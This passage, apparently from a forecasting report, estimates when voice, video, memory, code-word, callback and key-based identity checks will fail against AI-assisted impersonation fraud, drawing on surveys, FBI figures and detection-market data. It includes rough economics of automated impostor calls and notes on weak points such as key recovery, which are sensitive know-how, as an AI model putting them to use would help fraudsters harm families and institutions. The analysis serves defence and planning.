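**Keys.** Nearly all of the risk is in enrolment and recovery, where automated callers would let many more criminals attempt impersonation. Companies can prevent this with callbacks and spare keys, so the probability of failure stays below half. There is perhaps a 7% chance that someone publicly breaks the signatures themselves, through mathematics or a quantum computer, by the end of 2030. That chance would be much lower if AI were not progressing so fast in mathematics.

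### Institutions and households

Checks that rely on a person's face or voice will become useless at institutions first, probably two or three years before they do in households. Anyone in the world can call a bank's support line repeatedly, so the bank faces the best impostors and has to turn away nearly all of them. A family faces few impostors and can ask about shared experiences, such as what they did together last Sunday.

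Institutions also have more alternatives, such as holding payments, requiring keys and buying detection software. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion automated voice checks a year by 2028. But buying software takes time and money. A 2026 survey by the software company SAS and a fraud examiners' association found only 7% of organisations firmly ready for deepfake fraud, and 84% of respondents called budgets a major or moderate obstacle (SAS, *Deepfake fraud surges*). Gartner (2026) expects only 40% of government organisations to have a dedicated team against impersonation and disinformation by 2028.

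Households will get little of this directly. The protections useful to them are old and cheap, such as calling back or asking about a moment that was never recorded. If a family forgets to do either, a bank's payment delay may still protect them.

### Why failure could come more slowly

Criminals already make money without imitating anyone the victim knows. Losses from AI-linked investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $145,000 per complaint. Imitating someone's daughter requires finding her, a recording of her and her parents' phone number, and usually brings in less money. A gang with a working investment scam therefore gains little by switching.

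Surveys of companies also show no sign of a surge. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous year. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives the shares for audio calls (43%) and video calls (37%). Ucar reports that the shares were 41% and 35% in a 2026 survey of 297 leaders. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the surveys show no measurable change.

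That evidence is limited. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, and neither could count fakes that nobody noticed. They also count a company that received one fake call the same as a company that received five hundred, so attacks on the same companies could have multiplied without changing the percentage.

Countermeasures can also work without anyone recognising a fake. The number of British scams in which customers sent the money themselves fell by 20% in 2024, which Jagtiani and colleagues attribute to monitoring and deliberate delays. Losses from these scams fell by 2%, to just over £450 million, then rose again in 2025, though losses from diverted payments kept falling.

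If this case is right, voice and video checks on people you know would fail later, in the 2030s. The software would be good enough, but few criminals would use it to impersonate them.

### Why it could come faster

The strongest reason to expect earlier dates is that AI agents can now do the work that used to make personal impersonation unattractive to criminals. By published estimates, an automated profile costs about 16 cents and an automated call about 39 cents. At 55 cents a target, a criminal who gains $2,000 from each success breaks even with one success in about 3,600 attempts, not counting the cost of finding recordings and moving the money. Software can find the daughter, a recording of her voice and her parents' number overnight.

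Passing the same check also becomes less reassuring as the share of fake requests grows. In the accounts office, where one request in five was fake, a pass on a check with a likelihood ratio of 19 left the clerk 98.7% sure the request was genuine. Suppose automated callers multiply until four requests in five are fake. The odds that a request is genuine are then 1 to 4 before the check and 4.75 to 1 after a pass, which leaves the clerk only 83% sure.

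Lyu reports that some large retailers already get more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. At that rate, even a help desk that turned away 999 impostors in 1,000 would let at least one through on nearly two days in three. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) reports a warning from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, that AI callers can pass for ordinary customers and tie up support staff. Staff busy with such calls have less time to check each one.

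Agents also leave less time to react. Jagtiani and colleagues report that some frauds that imitate an executive now get to the transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, while wire fraud used to take two or three days. They also cite a survey in which 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before. Gartner forecast in 2025 that AI agents would halve the time criminals need to exploit exposed accounts by 2027. Impostors need stolen accounts to answer questions about shared memories.

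On balance, early failure seems more likely for the checks that institutions use, and later failure for those that families use. The most likely surprise is an AI agent that handles the whole fraud, from choosing the victim to answering questions on the call. Familiar voices, shared memories and key recovery would then all fail sooner as checks, because the same research would help the agent defeat all three.

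### Signs that would move the dates

| Check | A sign that the date is too late |
|---|---|
| Voice of someone you know | Investigators sample ordinary distress calls and find clones in most of them |
| Live video of someone you know | A fake colleague answers unplanned questions in a documented fraud, or the price of a custom fake falls from $16,000 to a few hundred dollars |
| Video with challenges | Researchers repeat the head-turning experiment with new software and the distortions are gone |
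| Writing style | Friends accept a current model as often as they accept the real person |
| Facts on record | Banks report that impostors answer as accurately as customers |
| Shared memories | Victims report callers who knew things the family had only ever discussed in private messages |
| Code words | Police describe gangs that ring one relative for the word and then use it on another |
| Callback | Complaints of stolen phone numbers, 971 to the FBI in 2025, pass 5,000 a year, or a large company loses money after a callback reaches an impostor |
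| Meeting someone you know | A robot passes as a particular person for several minutes in the same room |
| In-person document check | Border agencies find blended photographs in a noticeable share of genuine passports |
| Cryptographic keys | Help-desk intrusions spread from large companies to small ones, or governments bring forward their 2035 deadline for replacing today's signatures |

Other events would delay these failures. Gartner (2026) advises companies to require strong sign-in from everyone in an online meeting. If meeting software required this by default, someone impersonating a finance director would need a stolen account as well as a fake face. Daon points out that no standard method exists for testing deepfake detectors, so buyers can't compare suppliers' claims. An independent test on fakes that the suppliers haven't seen would show whether any detector deserves more trust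 than it gets in this report. Families would benefit most from a phone that warned of synthetic speech during a call, with very few false alarms.

The FBI normally publishes each year's figures the following spring, so the first broad test of the forecast should come in spring 2027, when there will be two years of AI-linked complaints to compare. If 2026 losses to AI-linked distress calls stay near the $5 million of 2025, the slow case becomes more likely. If they pass $50 million, the 2027 probability for familiar voices should roughly double, unless the FBI has changed how it labels complaints as AI-linked.
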